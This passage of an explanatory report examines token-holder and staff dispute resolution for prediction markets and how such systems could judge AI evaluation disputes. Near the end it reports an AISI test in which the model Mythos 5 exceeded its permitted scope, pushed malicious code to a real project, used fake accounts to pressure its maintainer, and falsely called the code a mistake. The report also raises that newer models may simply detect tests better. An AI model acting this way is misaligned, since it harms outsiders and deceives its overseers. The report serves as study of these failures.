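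A split also can't duplicate money that comes from elsewhere. Augur can create Yes and No versions of REP, but there is only one pool of DAI in the market on M and only one $50 million order from the customer. Even if honest holders keep valuable tokens in the No universe, the laboratory may already have its money.

### Making an attacker pay twice

In January 2026, Augur announced a redesign called Augur Lituus, which would make winning a fork more expensive. The Defiant's *Augur Reveals Lituus Oracle Infra to Fight Market Manipulation Across DeFi* reports that the system would create new REP after a fork and sell it at auction. An attacker would have to buy a controlling share before the fork and again in the auction.

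The designers estimate that an attack would cost about 134% of the token's fully diluted valuation (its price multiplied by the maximum supply), compared with about 92% under the previous design. The cost can exceed 100% because the attacker has to buy newly created tokens as well as existing ones.

The 92% figure is hard to reconcile with Augur's earlier theorem, under which an attacker never has to lose more than about half the value of all REP. The new estimate may include the rise in REP's price as the attacker buys it, which the theorem leaves out, so the two sets of figures shouldn't be compared directly.

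If honest buyers expect the false universe to be worthless, they have little reason to bid for its tokens at auction, and the attacker might get them cheaply. If the auction proceeds go back to REP holders in that universe, an attacker who owns most of the REP there would recover much of the second payment. The second purchase is a strong deterrent only if the rules prevent both outcomes.

Even at the designers' figure, the value of REP limits the protection. With REP valued at $9.72 million in June 2026, an attack would cost about $13.0 million under Lituus, compared with $8.9 million under the old design. The laboratory with $25 million in profit at stake could still afford it. On the day of the announcement, REP rose from about $0.74 to $0.97 before falling back to $0.78, so the cost of an attack briefly rose by almost a third.

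Under the new rules, lying would still pay better than telling the truth for someone whose outside interest is larger than the cost of the attack. The Lituus white paper's description of truth-telling as "a strictly dominant strategy", meaning that it would always pay better than lying, can't hold for that person. The Moon Fork didn't test the new auction. The Defiant reported while the fork was under way that it used Augur's existing rules and that Lituus was still a proposal.

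## What has happened when token holders ruled on disputed questions?

Augur's only fork was staged, and many Kleros cases are about entries in public lists. Most of the evidence on how token holders rule when strangers have real money at stake comes from Polymarket. The betting site has sent its disputes to holders of the UMA token since 2022, according to Finance Magnates' *Polymarket's Arbitration Model Faces Conflict-of-Interest Questions*. More than 1,150 Polymarket bets led to disputes between the start of 2026 and mid-May, according to Osipovich and Kessler's (2026) Wall Street Journal article *The mysterious crypto judges who settle Polymarket disputes*. In April, UMA votes settled 230 contracts with over $1 billion in trading, up from 79 contracts six months earlier, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion Dollar Polymarket Disputes*.

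### A fixed bond and a quick vote

When a Polymarket market ends, someone proposes an answer and puts up a bond. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the bond is usually $750 and that a challenger has to match it. The challenge window lasts between two hours and two days, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). If nobody challenges the answer, it becomes final. The question goes to a vote of token holders only after a second challenge (The Defiant, *$85M Polymarket Dispute Over Strategy's May Bitcoin Sale*).

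UMA holders then vote with their staked tokens, using the hash-and-reveal method, and the result takes two to four days. Liu et al. and Rahman et al. both report that a verdict needs 65% of the votes, more than the simple majority that Gensyn describes. UMA takes tokens from voters on the losing side and gives them to the winners, as Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* explains. It also penalises holders who don't vote.

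| | UMA on Polymarket | Augur |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit behind the first answer | Usually $750 | From 0.35 REP (about 31 cents) |
| Cost of challenging | The same amount | Rises each round, soon doubling |
| Who decides | Token holders, by a 65% vote | Whoever fills the last bond, or all holders in a fork |
| Time needed | Two to four days for the vote | Up to 20 weeks, plus 60 days for a fork |
| Where the losers' tokens go | To the winning voters | 80% to the winners, 20% burned |

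UMA's usual bond is about 2,400 times Augur's minimum first stake, so a careless or false proposal costs much more. Augur's bonds wouldn't pass $750 until round 12. But a UMA dispute never becomes more expensive, so someone with $1 million in a market pays the same to challenge an answer as someone with $1,000. UMA's vote is also final, and UMA pays anyone who votes with the majority, even when the majority is wrong. In Augur, people who back a false answer in a fork may be left with worthless tokens.

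### Most disputes are about timing

Few markets lead to a dispute. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (2026) found challenges in 1,634 of 529,408 Polymarket markets, or about one in 320.

Liu and colleagues collected 3,323 UMA votes from before June 2026. In 54% of them, the verdict was "too early", meaning someone had proposed an answer before the market's rules allowed one. Voters chose Yes in 25% of cases, No in 19% and "unknown" in 2%. Anyone can usually tell whether a proposal is premature by checking the contract and the date, so UMA's voters could get most verdicts right and still be unreliable on hard questions.

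Disputed markets are hard to identify in advance. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave four language models the rules of 1,098 Polymarket events, half of which had ended in a dispute. The best model identified the disputed ones with 57% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers concluded that disputes come mainly from later developments, such as conflicting news reports or slow official confirmation. Better models might spot more loopholes, but the result suggests that careful drafting can't prevent every dispute.

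### The Ukraine minerals deal

The clearest false verdict involved the market "Ukraine agrees to Trump mineral deal before April?", which drew about $7 million in trading in early 2025. In February, Ukraine and the United States seemed to have reached a deal. UMA's voters ruled that it didn't count as a full agreement, and the deal soon fell through.

People who had bet on Yes tried again in March. According to Astral Codex Ten, they picked a time when Polymarket's staff were out of the office and few people were voting, then flooded the discussion with arguments that the February agreement had counted after all. With two minutes left in the vote, a Polymarket employee announced that the answer should be No. Voters had too little time to switch, so Polymarket changed its opinion to match their votes, and Yes won with 99% of the vote.

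Liu and colleagues point out that public evidence showed no qualifying agreement existed and the market wasn't yet ready to be settled. The right verdict was "too early", which UMA's voters give more often than any other. According to a news report they cite from 26 March 2025, Polymarket called the episode an "unprecedented" governance attack by a large UMA holder.

By Gensyn's account, that holder had more than 25% of the voting tokens, still well short of 65%. A 99% result means nearly everyone else voted Yes too. Some may have believed the arguments, while others may have expected Yes to win and wanted to avoid a penalty. Rahman and colleagues cite this market as an example of how voters can become afraid to vote for the truth when large holders visibly back a false answer. Buterin predicted this problem in 2014.

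Hiding the votes doesn't prevent this, because voters can still talk to each other. Anyone can post in the chatroom where UMA holders debate a case. Risk Labs, which operates UMA, warns there that some commenters "may attempt to influence vote outcomes for their own profit", according to a Bloomberg article excerpted by skybrian. So UMA's voters don't decide in isolation, as a Schelling point requires, and some of the people they hear from may have bet on the result.

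### Was it a suit?

A much larger market, with more than $200 million in trading, asked whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit between 22 May and 30 June 2025. He had vowed not to wear one until the war was over. Traders disagreed after he attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some called the outfit a suit, while others objected that it lacked a tie or that the pieces didn't match. Wen and colleagues report that people proposed both Yes and No, that others challenged both proposals, and that token holders finally voted No.

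UMA's voters could reasonably have followed either UMA's earlier ruling or more recent press coverage, but the two conflicted. When Zelensky wore a similar jacket to the Pope's funeral, most news organisations declined to call it a suit, and UMA ruled that it wasn't one. Over the following months, some of the press began to use the word. According to Astral Codex Ten, voters switched sides several times before settling on No. A menswear commentator told Wired that the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't think of it as one.

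Losing traders said a few large holders had controlled the vote. Hart Lambur, a co-founder of UMA, rejected the claims of manipulation. Even a full list of who voted and what they had bet wouldn't show that No was wrong, because informed people with nothing at stake disagreed too. In the minerals case, by contrast, a fact contradicted the verdict.

Unclear wording can also make manipulation easier to hide. A large holder who votes for an obvious falsehood risks damaging confidence in UMA and lowering the value of their own tokens. If both answers are defensible, they can vote for whichever pays them more and say they read the rules that way. One critic quoted by The Defiant complained that large holders "weaponize ambiguous rules" to save their bets, though the critic was promoting a rival system.

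### One word, hundreds of millions of dollars

Arguments over wording have continued since. In June 2026, traders disagreed about whether the United States and Iran had made a "permanent peace deal" by the 15th. The rules required an agreement to state that hostilities had ended or would permanently cease, or to clearly signal a "lasting end to hostilities". The Block's *Trump comments fuel dispute over Polymarket's $120 million 'permanent' Iran peace deal* reported more than $120 million in trading. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) gave a figure almost three times as high, possibly because it includes related contracts.

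The two governments had reached an interim agreement. Some bettors threatened to sue over the ruling, according to Ynet's *Bettors threaten lawsuit over Polymarket's Iran deal ruling*. They argued that the United States had never made the official announcement the rules called for, and that the two countries had signed only a memorandum of understanding. Voters could check whether the United States had made an announcement, but they had to interpret the contract to decide whether an interim agreement could be permanent.

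An $85 million dispute in the same month concerned Strategy, a company that holds large amounts of bitcoin. Strategy sold some in May, before the market's deadline, but disclosed the sale after the deadline. Polymarket clarified the rules on 1 June, and the dispute followed. DeFi Rate's *Polymarket Trader Loses $500K After Rules Change on Microstrategy BTC Market* describes the clarification as a rule change that cost one trader half a million dollars. The final ruling was No, and traders sued Polymarket. A contract on an AI score could cause the same dispute if a laboratory ran the test before the deadline but published the result a day after it.

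Polymarket states in its terms of use that it "is not responsible for any disputes" about how contracts resolve. Its clarifications are formally only advice to UMA's voters, but Astral Codex Ten says voters follow them almost every time because each voter expects the others to. Polymarket can therefore decide many disputes without casting a vote.

In late 2025, traders bet more than $59 million on whether Polymarket would launch its American platform by the end of the year. In November the company quietly opened the platform to a small group of testers, and traders disagreed about whether that made it "live". Bloomberg's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (2025) reported that the question went to a vote of UMA token holders. The dispute was particularly awkward because Polymarket had written the question and also controlled the event. An AI laboratory would be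 in a similar position if it ran a market on its own model.

### Who are the voters?

The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg each traced UMA's voters through public blockchain records in May 2026. Bloomberg found that nine wallets had cast about half of all UMA votes in Polymarket disputes over three years. Gensyn credits this finding to the Journal, but Briefs (2026) and DeFi Rate attribute it to Bloomberg. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes.

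The Journal also linked at least 60% of active UMA voters to Polymarket accounts. In roughly one dispute in five, at least one voter had money in the market they were judging. Both shares are minimums, since a careful voter can bet from an account that nobody can link to them. Gensyn puts the number of such disputes at more than 300 in a year, which would mean the Journal examined about 1,500. Osipovich and Kessler note that nothing prevents holders from voting on their own bets.

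A group with half the votes needs only 30% of the remaining votes to reach the 65% threshold, and no answer can pass without some of the group's support. In late 2025 Rahman and colleagues found that the 13 largest wallets together held enough votes to pass a verdict. The biggest wallets have been on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted in, but that doesn't show whether they were good judges, because holders with that many votes would usually win even when they were wrong.

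The Journal's findings are strong evidence of conflicts of interest, but much weaker evidence of false verdicts. A voter with $50 on Yes may have voted Yes because it was true. To measure the harm, someone would have to remove the votes of everyone with a bet, count how many verdicts changed, and check which of those had been wrong.

Liu and colleagues asked when a false verdict would have been worth buying. For 3,029 disputed markets, they compared the money in the market at the time of the challenge with the value of the UMA stake needed to control the vote. In 24 markets (0.8%), the money in the market was larger. Like Augur's formula, this comparison overstates what an attacker could take from the market and leaves out gains elsewhere. It also overstates the attacker's loss, since UMA doesn't confiscate the stake of a majority that passes a false verdict.

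### Kalshi's staff decide

Kalshi's own staff decide whether an event meets the terms of a contract, without holding a vote. A spokesperson told Barron's (Devor, 2026) that the company tries to avoid disputes by drafting contracts with provisions for "all possible event scenarios".

Kalshi has faced disputes over its markets, including one about Cardi B's halftime appearance. Another Kalshi market was on how many people had watched the 2025 Oscars, and was to be settled when a major news source published the number. The New York Times published a preliminary figure within minutes of the ceremony, without saying it was preliminary, and a higher one the next day. Kalshi paid out on the first figure, so traders who had bet on the correct number lost, Astral Codex Ten reports.

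When staff decide, no one can win a vote by buying up tokens. But traders have to trust the company, and they can't inspect its reasoning the way journalists inspected UMA's votes. Domer, who has traded on prediction markets since 2007, told Devor that neither company had worked out its process and that both needed to be far more open about it.

### Betting on AI leaderboards

Voters in markets on AI results mostly don't have to decide which model is best. Polymarket's contract on the Chatbot Arena score and Kalshi's on the LiveBench coding table both replace that vague question with one that anybody can answer by looking at a public leaderboard. Wen and colleagues found that sports, politics and cryptocurrency made up 69% of disputed Polymarket events, so disputes over AI results probably fall within the remaining 31%.

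If a leaderboard decides the outcome, it can become a target for manipulation. Polymarket ran a market on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad, with rules that relied on maps from the Institute for the Study of War. A few hours before the deadline, someone at the institute changed the map to show the town in Russian hands. Polymarket resolved the market to Yes, and the Russian advance then disappeared from the map. The institute called the edit "unapproved" and dismissed a staff member. Astral Codex Ten estimates from the size of the market that the cheater made hundreds of thousands of dollars.

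Anyone who can edit a leaderboard could do the same, and a larger bond or a better jury would not help if the contract is settled by whatever the page shows.

The people being bet on can also change the result legitimately. Brian Armstrong, the chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended an earnings call by reading out a list of words because people had bet on whether anyone would say them. That market was worth about $50,000, and Armstrong later called the stunt trolling. A laboratory could similarly hold back a model or release one early to affect a leaderboard on a particular day. The verdict would be correct under the contract but a poor guide to which company was ahead.

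If the contract on model M named a leaderboard that showed 82%, UMA's voters would rule for the laboratory without considering whether M had been trained on the test questions. The challenger's complaint would matter only if the contract were about M's ability, and the voters would then be judging a question more like the one about the suit.

### How often were the verdicts wrong?

Wen and colleagues compared UMA's rulings with answers from five language models that could search the web. They took 259 Polymarket markets that had been disputed and had reached a final result, asked each model about each market three times, and used that model's majority answer. DeepSeek V3.1's answers matched UMA's results in 232 markets, or 90%. A search version of GPT-4o had the lowest match rate, at 71%.

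The study treats UMA's result as the correct answer, so it would have marked a model correct for repeating one of UMA's mistakes. The researchers told the models to use only information from before the ruling, but a web search could still have turned up reports of it. The sample may also contain many easy cases. In the study's typical dispute, someone challenges the first proposal and the second goes unchallenged. If The Defiant is right that a vote requires two challenges, token holders never decided those markets.

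If UMA was wrong in all 27 markets where DeepSeek disagreed with it, though, its error rate among disputes would be about 10%. Only one market in 320 has a dispute, so that would mean about one false verdict for every 3,000 markets. But traders also care about how much money is involved. By October 2025, disputed events accounted for $972 million in trading, at least a fifth of it in the suit market.

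Of the prominent disputes that Astral Codex Ten reviewed, only the minerals deal seemed to be an outright failure, while the others involved rules that really were ambiguous. The review covers only a handful of famous disputes, so it can't give an error rate. In Liu and colleagues' data, voters chose "unknown", meaning that a question had no clear answer, in only 4% of votes, even after excluding the "too early" cases. If more than 4% of those questions were truly ambiguous, UMA has been paying one side in full on questions that Augur's rules would treat as Invalid.

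A better estimate would require independent experts to judge a random sample of disputes without knowing the verdicts or having money in the markets. They would need to mark questions that had no clear answer, so that disagreements about wording weren't counted as errors. They would also have to check some of the 99.7% of markets that nobody challenged, because a false answer that everyone overlooks becomes final within two days and never appears in the record of disputes.

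## Which disputes over AI evaluations can be checked?

Someone who challenges an AI evaluation may object to the arithmetic, the answer key, the way the laboratory ran the test, a judgement of quality, or an explanation of why a model behaved as it did. Each objection needs different evidence, and a jury of strangers can't always see it. In the dispute over model M, for example, the challenger objects to leaked questions, not to the arithmetic.

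### Was the score computed correctly?

A referee can settle a dispute over the arithmetic by repeating only the first step at which two runs of the same program start with the same numbers and produce different ones. The same method can settle disputed computations on blockchain networks.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud et al., 2025) turns this idea into a procedure for machine learning. Most of the team works at Gensyn, which builds tools for running AI models on other people's computers. Both parties save the state of the computation at regular checkpoints and send the referee a hash of each saved state. If two hashes match, the states do too. The referee finds the first checkpoint where the hashes differ, and both parties then rerun the computation leading up to it with more closely spaced checkpoints.

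Suppose a run has 8,000 steps and each party reports 20 evenly spaced checkpoints. The first comparison narrows the disagreement to 400 steps, the second to 20, and the third to one. That step contains many operations, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers, so the parties send a hash for each operation and the referee finds the first hash that differs.

If one party used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the model's specification. If the inputs differ, the referee can trace them back to an earlier point on which both parties agreed. The referee has to do the calculation only if the same inputs led to different outputs, and this takes about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. With 20 checkpoints at each level, the parties have to repeat about 5% of the run. Arun and colleagues describe the procedure mainly for training, but it also works when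 someone runs a finished model on a benchmark.

The search works only if honest parties get exactly the same numbers, down to the last binary digit. Ordinary AI hardware doesn't guarantee this, because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many programs use, adding 1 to 100 million and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, because the 1 is lost in rounding, while subtracting first and then adding 1 gives 1. Graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models, split long sums into parts, and different chips split them differently. Without a fixed order, the referee could find a first difference between two honest parties and declare one of them a cheat.

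Arun and colleagues wrote a software library called RepOps that fixes the order of floating-point operations. With it, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters took 98% longer to run. Since two parties have to run the model, a checked run uses about four times as much computing time as an ordinary one. A cryptographic proof of correctness would take at least 10,000 times as much computing time as the run itself. But the 2025 version of RepOps supported only 32-bit arithmetic and a single GPU, which rules out the largest models.

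Gensyn has since put both tools into a product called Judge, in which an AI model grades answers. Gensyn objects in *Introducing Judge* to using closed models such as GPT-5 as graders, because their owners can change them without telling anyone. Judge was first used to decide a game in which AI models bet on the answer to a reasoning problem while evidence came out step by step. Gensyn lists benchmarks and dispute resolution among possible later uses. According to Gensyn's *Verde Verification System In Production*, the two computer operators who run a task must first agree on its setup, including the model and the data.

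A successful check proves that the stated program, run on the stated inputs, produced the stated output. Ortega, Decker and Boneville, writing for Gensyn, warn that such a record "is not a lie detector" and can't show whether a benchmark was well designed. It also can't show that a score is typical, because if an evaluator got a lucky run and recorded all the settings, including those that control randomness, an exact rerun would produce the same score.

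The guarantee also requires at least one of the parties to be honest. If both report false results, the referee will expose one and accept the other's result. In a staked dispute, a challenger could be the honest party, but only with access to the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). Laboratories keep the weights of their best models secret, so the laboratory that developed M would have to give them to the challenger or to someone both sides trusted.

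Ethereum's smart contracts also have no built-in way to do this kind of arithmetic, so an Augur or Kleros contract couldn't act as the referee without further work, which Arun and colleagues leave for the future. Until then, jurors could repeat the one disputed operation on their own computers. This is about as clear-cut as a question about AI can be, because anyone who repeats the operation correctly will get the same answer.

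### Is the answer key right?

A laboratory can compute a score correctly and still get a misleading result if the benchmark's answers are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema et al., 2024), the best-known audit of this problem, used human reviewers to re-examine 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects, and estimated that 6.49% of all the benchmark's questions contain errors. In virology, 57% of the questions examined had errors. Some had the wrong answer marked as correct, while others had no correct option, had more than one, or were too unclear to answer.

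MMLU has about 14,000 test questions, so an error rate of 6.49% means roughly 900 faulty ones. In Yang and colleagues' collusion test, the two rival models were only 0.56 points apart on MMLU, or about 80 questions.

The error rate doesn't determine how far off a model's score is, though. When the key is wrong, a model loses a mark if it gives the true answer and gains one if it makes the same mistake as the key. Suppose test B has 1,000 questions, the key marks 820 of M's answers correct, and the contract pays out at 80% or above. If 65 questions are faulty, the challenger has to show that M gained at least 21 more marks from them than it lost.

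Even then, the verdict may depend on how the contract treats faulty questions. In the worst case for the laboratory, M wrongly got credit for all 65. Regrading those answers as wrong gives M 755 out of 1,000, or 75.5%, and the challenger wins. But if the faulty questions are unclear or have no correct option, it might seem fairer to delete them. M then scores 755 out of 935, or 80.7%, and the laboratory wins. The jurors could agree about every question and still not know which side to pay, so the contract should specify in advance how to treat faulty ones.

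A juror would need to see each disputed question, its official answer and a reliable source for the correct answer. Few jurors could judge a virology question unaided, but many could follow a specialist's short explanation that cites a textbook. If two specialists each charged $100 an hour and spent 15 minutes on each question, checking 65 questions would cost $3,250 and checking the whole test would cost $50,000. A challenger who already knows which questions are faulty therefore has a large advantage over one who has to search for them.

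MMLU is public, so a challenger can publish everything. Many newer benchmarks have private questions to stop laboratories from training on them. Publishing 65 of these questions for a jury would make them useless for future tests, and the benchmark's owner would have to write replacements. The owner could instead show them only to jurors who agreed to keep them secret, but that agreement would be hard to enforce with anonymous token holders.

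Informed people should nearly always agree that an answer key is wrong when it contradicts an established fact. They will agree less often about whether a question is too vague to count.

### Did the laboratory follow the protocol?

In April 2025, Meta released a model called Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its score on LMArena, the leaderboard formerly known as Chatbot Arena. Visitors to LMArena type in a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the answer they prefer. Maverick's score of 1417 put it in second place. But Meta disclosed in the small print of its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the model the public could download.

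LMArena said publicly that Meta's interpretation of its policy did not match what it expected from model providers, and that Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to appeal to voters. It published more than 2,000 of the head-to-head comparisons so that people could judge the answers. It also tested the version Meta had actually released, which came 32nd.

Establishing these facts required no secret information. A jury would need the leaderboard's rules on the day of the submission, a record of which version Meta submitted, and the version it released. All three could be public, and reviewing them would take an hour or two. Testing the released version takes more work because thousands of people have to vote on its answers, but LMArena had reason to do that anyway.

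It is less clear whether Meta broke a rule. It had disclosed the difference, though not prominently, and LMArena changed its policy afterwards, which suggests the old wording left some room for Meta's reading. A market on "Will Llama 4 Maverick reach the top three?" would have led to the same kind of argument as Zelensky's suit. Traders would have agreed about what happened but disagreed about whether the experimental version counted as Llama 4 Maverick. A contract that named the exact version, or required it to be publicly downloadable, would have avoided the argument.

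A laboratory can also get an inflated score without breaking the rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private versions on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. If a laboratory tested 27 equally good versions and published only the best result, that result would on average be too high by about twice the standard error, which is the typical size of the random error in a score. Meta's versions probably weren't equally good, so we can't use this figure to work out how much it gained. But a jury asked only whether the published score was genuine would have to say yes.

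Some protocol disputes depend on evidence that only the laboratory has. People also accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions, and Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led its generative AI work, denied it. Settling the challenger's similar claim about M would require searching its training data for the test questions. An auditor could find exact copies fairly easily but might miss translated or reworded ones, and people could disagree about how similar a question has to be before it counts as leaked. A laboratory is unlikely to publish its training data to settle one dispute, since the data is commercially valuable and may include copyrighted or personal material.

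### Is the work any good?

Many tasks that people now want AI to do, such as open-ended research, have no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent try to answer the central questions of two research papers. The papers were not yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. They asked researchers who had written the papers to grade the results.

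Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional credit for GPUs. It had to produce a paper good enough for a leading AI conference. The first question was about the "personas" that language models adopt. The second was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike its training data.

The reviewers rejected both papers, giving the first a 2 and the second a 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). David Africa, who reviewed the first, called its experiments and methods "bizarre". Viet Nguyen objected that the second paper had tried a few signals without success and then concluded that no useful signal existed. Both reviewers were confident in their grades.

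These judges were unusually well qualified, but they may have been biased. They had spent months on their own answers to the same questions, they knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had co-authored the study that reported the results. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the first two as possible sources of bias. They argue that the papers were so poor that any bias hardly mattered, and some of the evidence supports them. For example, both papers ran onto a tenth page when the conference allowed nine, and the organisers could have rejected them without review for that alone.

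Any juror could quickly settle a contract about the page limit, but it would be a poor substitute for the question people care about, which is whether the agents "did research". The answer depends on what counts as research. The agents completed all the engineering without human help, and both reviewers found some minor results interesting. Before the experiment, 12 of the study's collaborators gave a median estimate of a 30% chance of a paper that deserved at least a weak acceptance, and a 60% chance of one with findings that interested the original authors. Someone who bet on success would have lost under the first definition and won under the second.

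Each paper received one set of grades, so the study can't show how often two qualified reviewers would agree. NeurIPS, the conference in question, tested this on papers by human researchers in 2014 and 2021 by sending the same submissions to two separate committees. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Reviewers presumably agree more often about very bad papers, but disputes are more likely over borderline ones, where each side thinks it has a chance of winning.

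A juror in such a dispute would need to read the paper, examine the code and experiment logs, and know the field well enough to tell whether the result was new. Kirgis and colleagues say this takes experts days per paper, which is why they studied only two. If an expert costs $1,000 a day and needs three days, one careful vote costs $3,000, or 150 times the $20 fee in the Kleros example. A first jury of three would cost $9,000, and the appeal jury of seven would cost another $21,000.

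Evaluators can have legitimate reasons to withhold evidence. Kirgis and colleagues released the logs for the first paper, which has since become public. They withheld the agent's paper and detailed logs for the second because these would have revealed its human authors' unpublished work. Using unpublished papers made the test fair, but it also kept outsiders from checking half of the result.

### What does the behaviour mean?

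In late July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested how well several AI models could break into computer networks by having them try to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left the models connected to the internet and turned off the filters that normally block hacking. Some of the models began to act against real people and organisations.

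AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October, and they agree on the main events. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 acted outside the permitted scope in nine of its 43 runs.

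In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the test. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to approve it. When another developer warned that the code was malicious, Mythos 5 called it an honest mistake, pretended to fix it and tried to add the code again, XenoSpectrum reports. The maintainer never approved the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Logs and public comments record all of this, so informed people would agree on what Mythos 5 did.

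It is much harder to establish whether Mythos 5 was treating the maintainer as a real person. In August, AISI said it didn't yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it had believed it was in a fictional scenario (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). The logs didn't settle this, because Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" created for the test.

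Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, investigated this for AISI by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to include as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every sample they observed, even with all 16 added. When they also inserted a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts. Yet when they stopped and asked it directly, it often said an attack would harm a real person.

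The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue with the task. For instance, it often treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers keep such a file. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers identified in the models' answers supported the view that the maintainer wasn't real. This is good evidence of a bias but weaker evidence of its cause, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they lack the information about Mythos 5's training that they would need to be confident.

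The result also depends on which question the researchers asked the models. When they asked whether an attack would harm a real person, six of the seven models they compared often said yes and attacked anyway. When they asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of such a contradiction between answer and action in just three. A contract on whether a model "knew" that its target was real could therefore pay out differently depending on which question the jurors relied on.

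Anthropic called the use of fake identities "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026). This is compatible with AISI's diagnosis of motivated reasoning, because Mythos 5 could deceive the maintainer about who was writing while also reasoning badly about whether the maintainer existed.

The accounts do differ on why newer models behaved better. In a larger set of 100 simulated scenarios, Järviniemi and colleagues found that Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Anthropic's Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed. AISI's researchers say they can't tell whether the newer models are better behaved or just better at noticing when they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility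 that it was being tested in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often.

Anthropic says that training may have helped, and AISI says that it can't rule out another explanation. Both statements can be true, but a dispute system has to declare a winner. A contract on whether Anthropic had fixed the problem would therefore force jurors to choose between the two positions without the evidence that could decide the matter, such as details of how Anthropic trained the newer models, or tests that those models couldn't recognise as tests.

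The two organisations also had interests of their own. Anthropic benefits if people believe that its training has improved. AISI designed the test and admitted that its choices had "to some degree" enabled the behaviour. Some of its instructions mistakenly put the network needed for the intended solution off limits, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden network in seven of the ten runs with that error. An impartial juror would have to divide the blame between the model and the people who set the task.

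Few people could do this work because few can see the evidence. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a small number of researchers on each side could read the full transcripts, while a larger group saw versions with sensitive details removed. The full versions identify people Mythos 5 targeted and describe methods that others could copy. AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. A randomly drawn jury would see only the redacted versions, at best.

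Anthropic's handling of four earlier incidents suggests how much time and work a thorough review takes. METR's agreement to investigate them lets Anthropic's employees share confidential information and initially runs for eight weeks, whereas UMA's voters take only a few days. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a first search of about 141,000 transcripts that missed one of the four. Anthropic later scanned 481 million and used Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. A jury that sees only the transcripts a laboratory has chosen to submit can't know what a wider search would find.

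The table compares the five kinds of dispute. The costs are rough, and the dollar figures use the hourly and daily rates assumed above.

| What the dispute is about | Case | What a juror needs to see | Can it be published? | Cost of review | Would informed people agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | Verde and Judge | The first operation on which two runs differ | Yes for open models, but rerunning a closed one requires secret weights | About four times an ordinary run | Almost always |
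| Answer key | MMLU audit | The question, the official answer and a reliable source | Yes for public tests, but publishing private questions spoils them | About $50 per question | Usually, except about vague questions |
| Protocol | Llama 4 on LMArena | The rules on the day, and the versions submitted and released | Usually, but not training data | A few hours, or far more to search training data | On the facts, but not always on whether they broke a rule |
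| Quality of work | Two AI-written research papers | The paper, code and logs, plus expert knowledge | Often, unless it reveals unpublished work | About $3,000 per expert | On very bad work, but often not on borderline work |
| Meaning of behaviour | Mythos 5 in AISI's test | Full transcripts, repeat experiments and training details | Only in part, for security and privacy reasons | Weeks of work by specialists | On what the model did, but often not on why |

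## Can people paid to agree settle a question without a crisp answer?

A juror deciding whether model M saw the test questions can't look at M's training data but still has to vote. Kleros pays jurors who match the final ruling and takes a deposit from those who don't. The designers of SchellingCoin and Kleros expect voters to converge on the truth because strangers can each find it independently, so jurors who can't find it need something else to converge on.

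The dispute over M offers several candidates. The laboratory's 82% is already on the public record. The laboratory may be better known than the challenger, so jurors may expect each other to trust it. They may read the contract literally, since M did score 82% under the published protocol. Or they may notice which side has more money and assume that it will keep appealing until it wins. Jurors could rely on any of these without looking at evidence about the training data.

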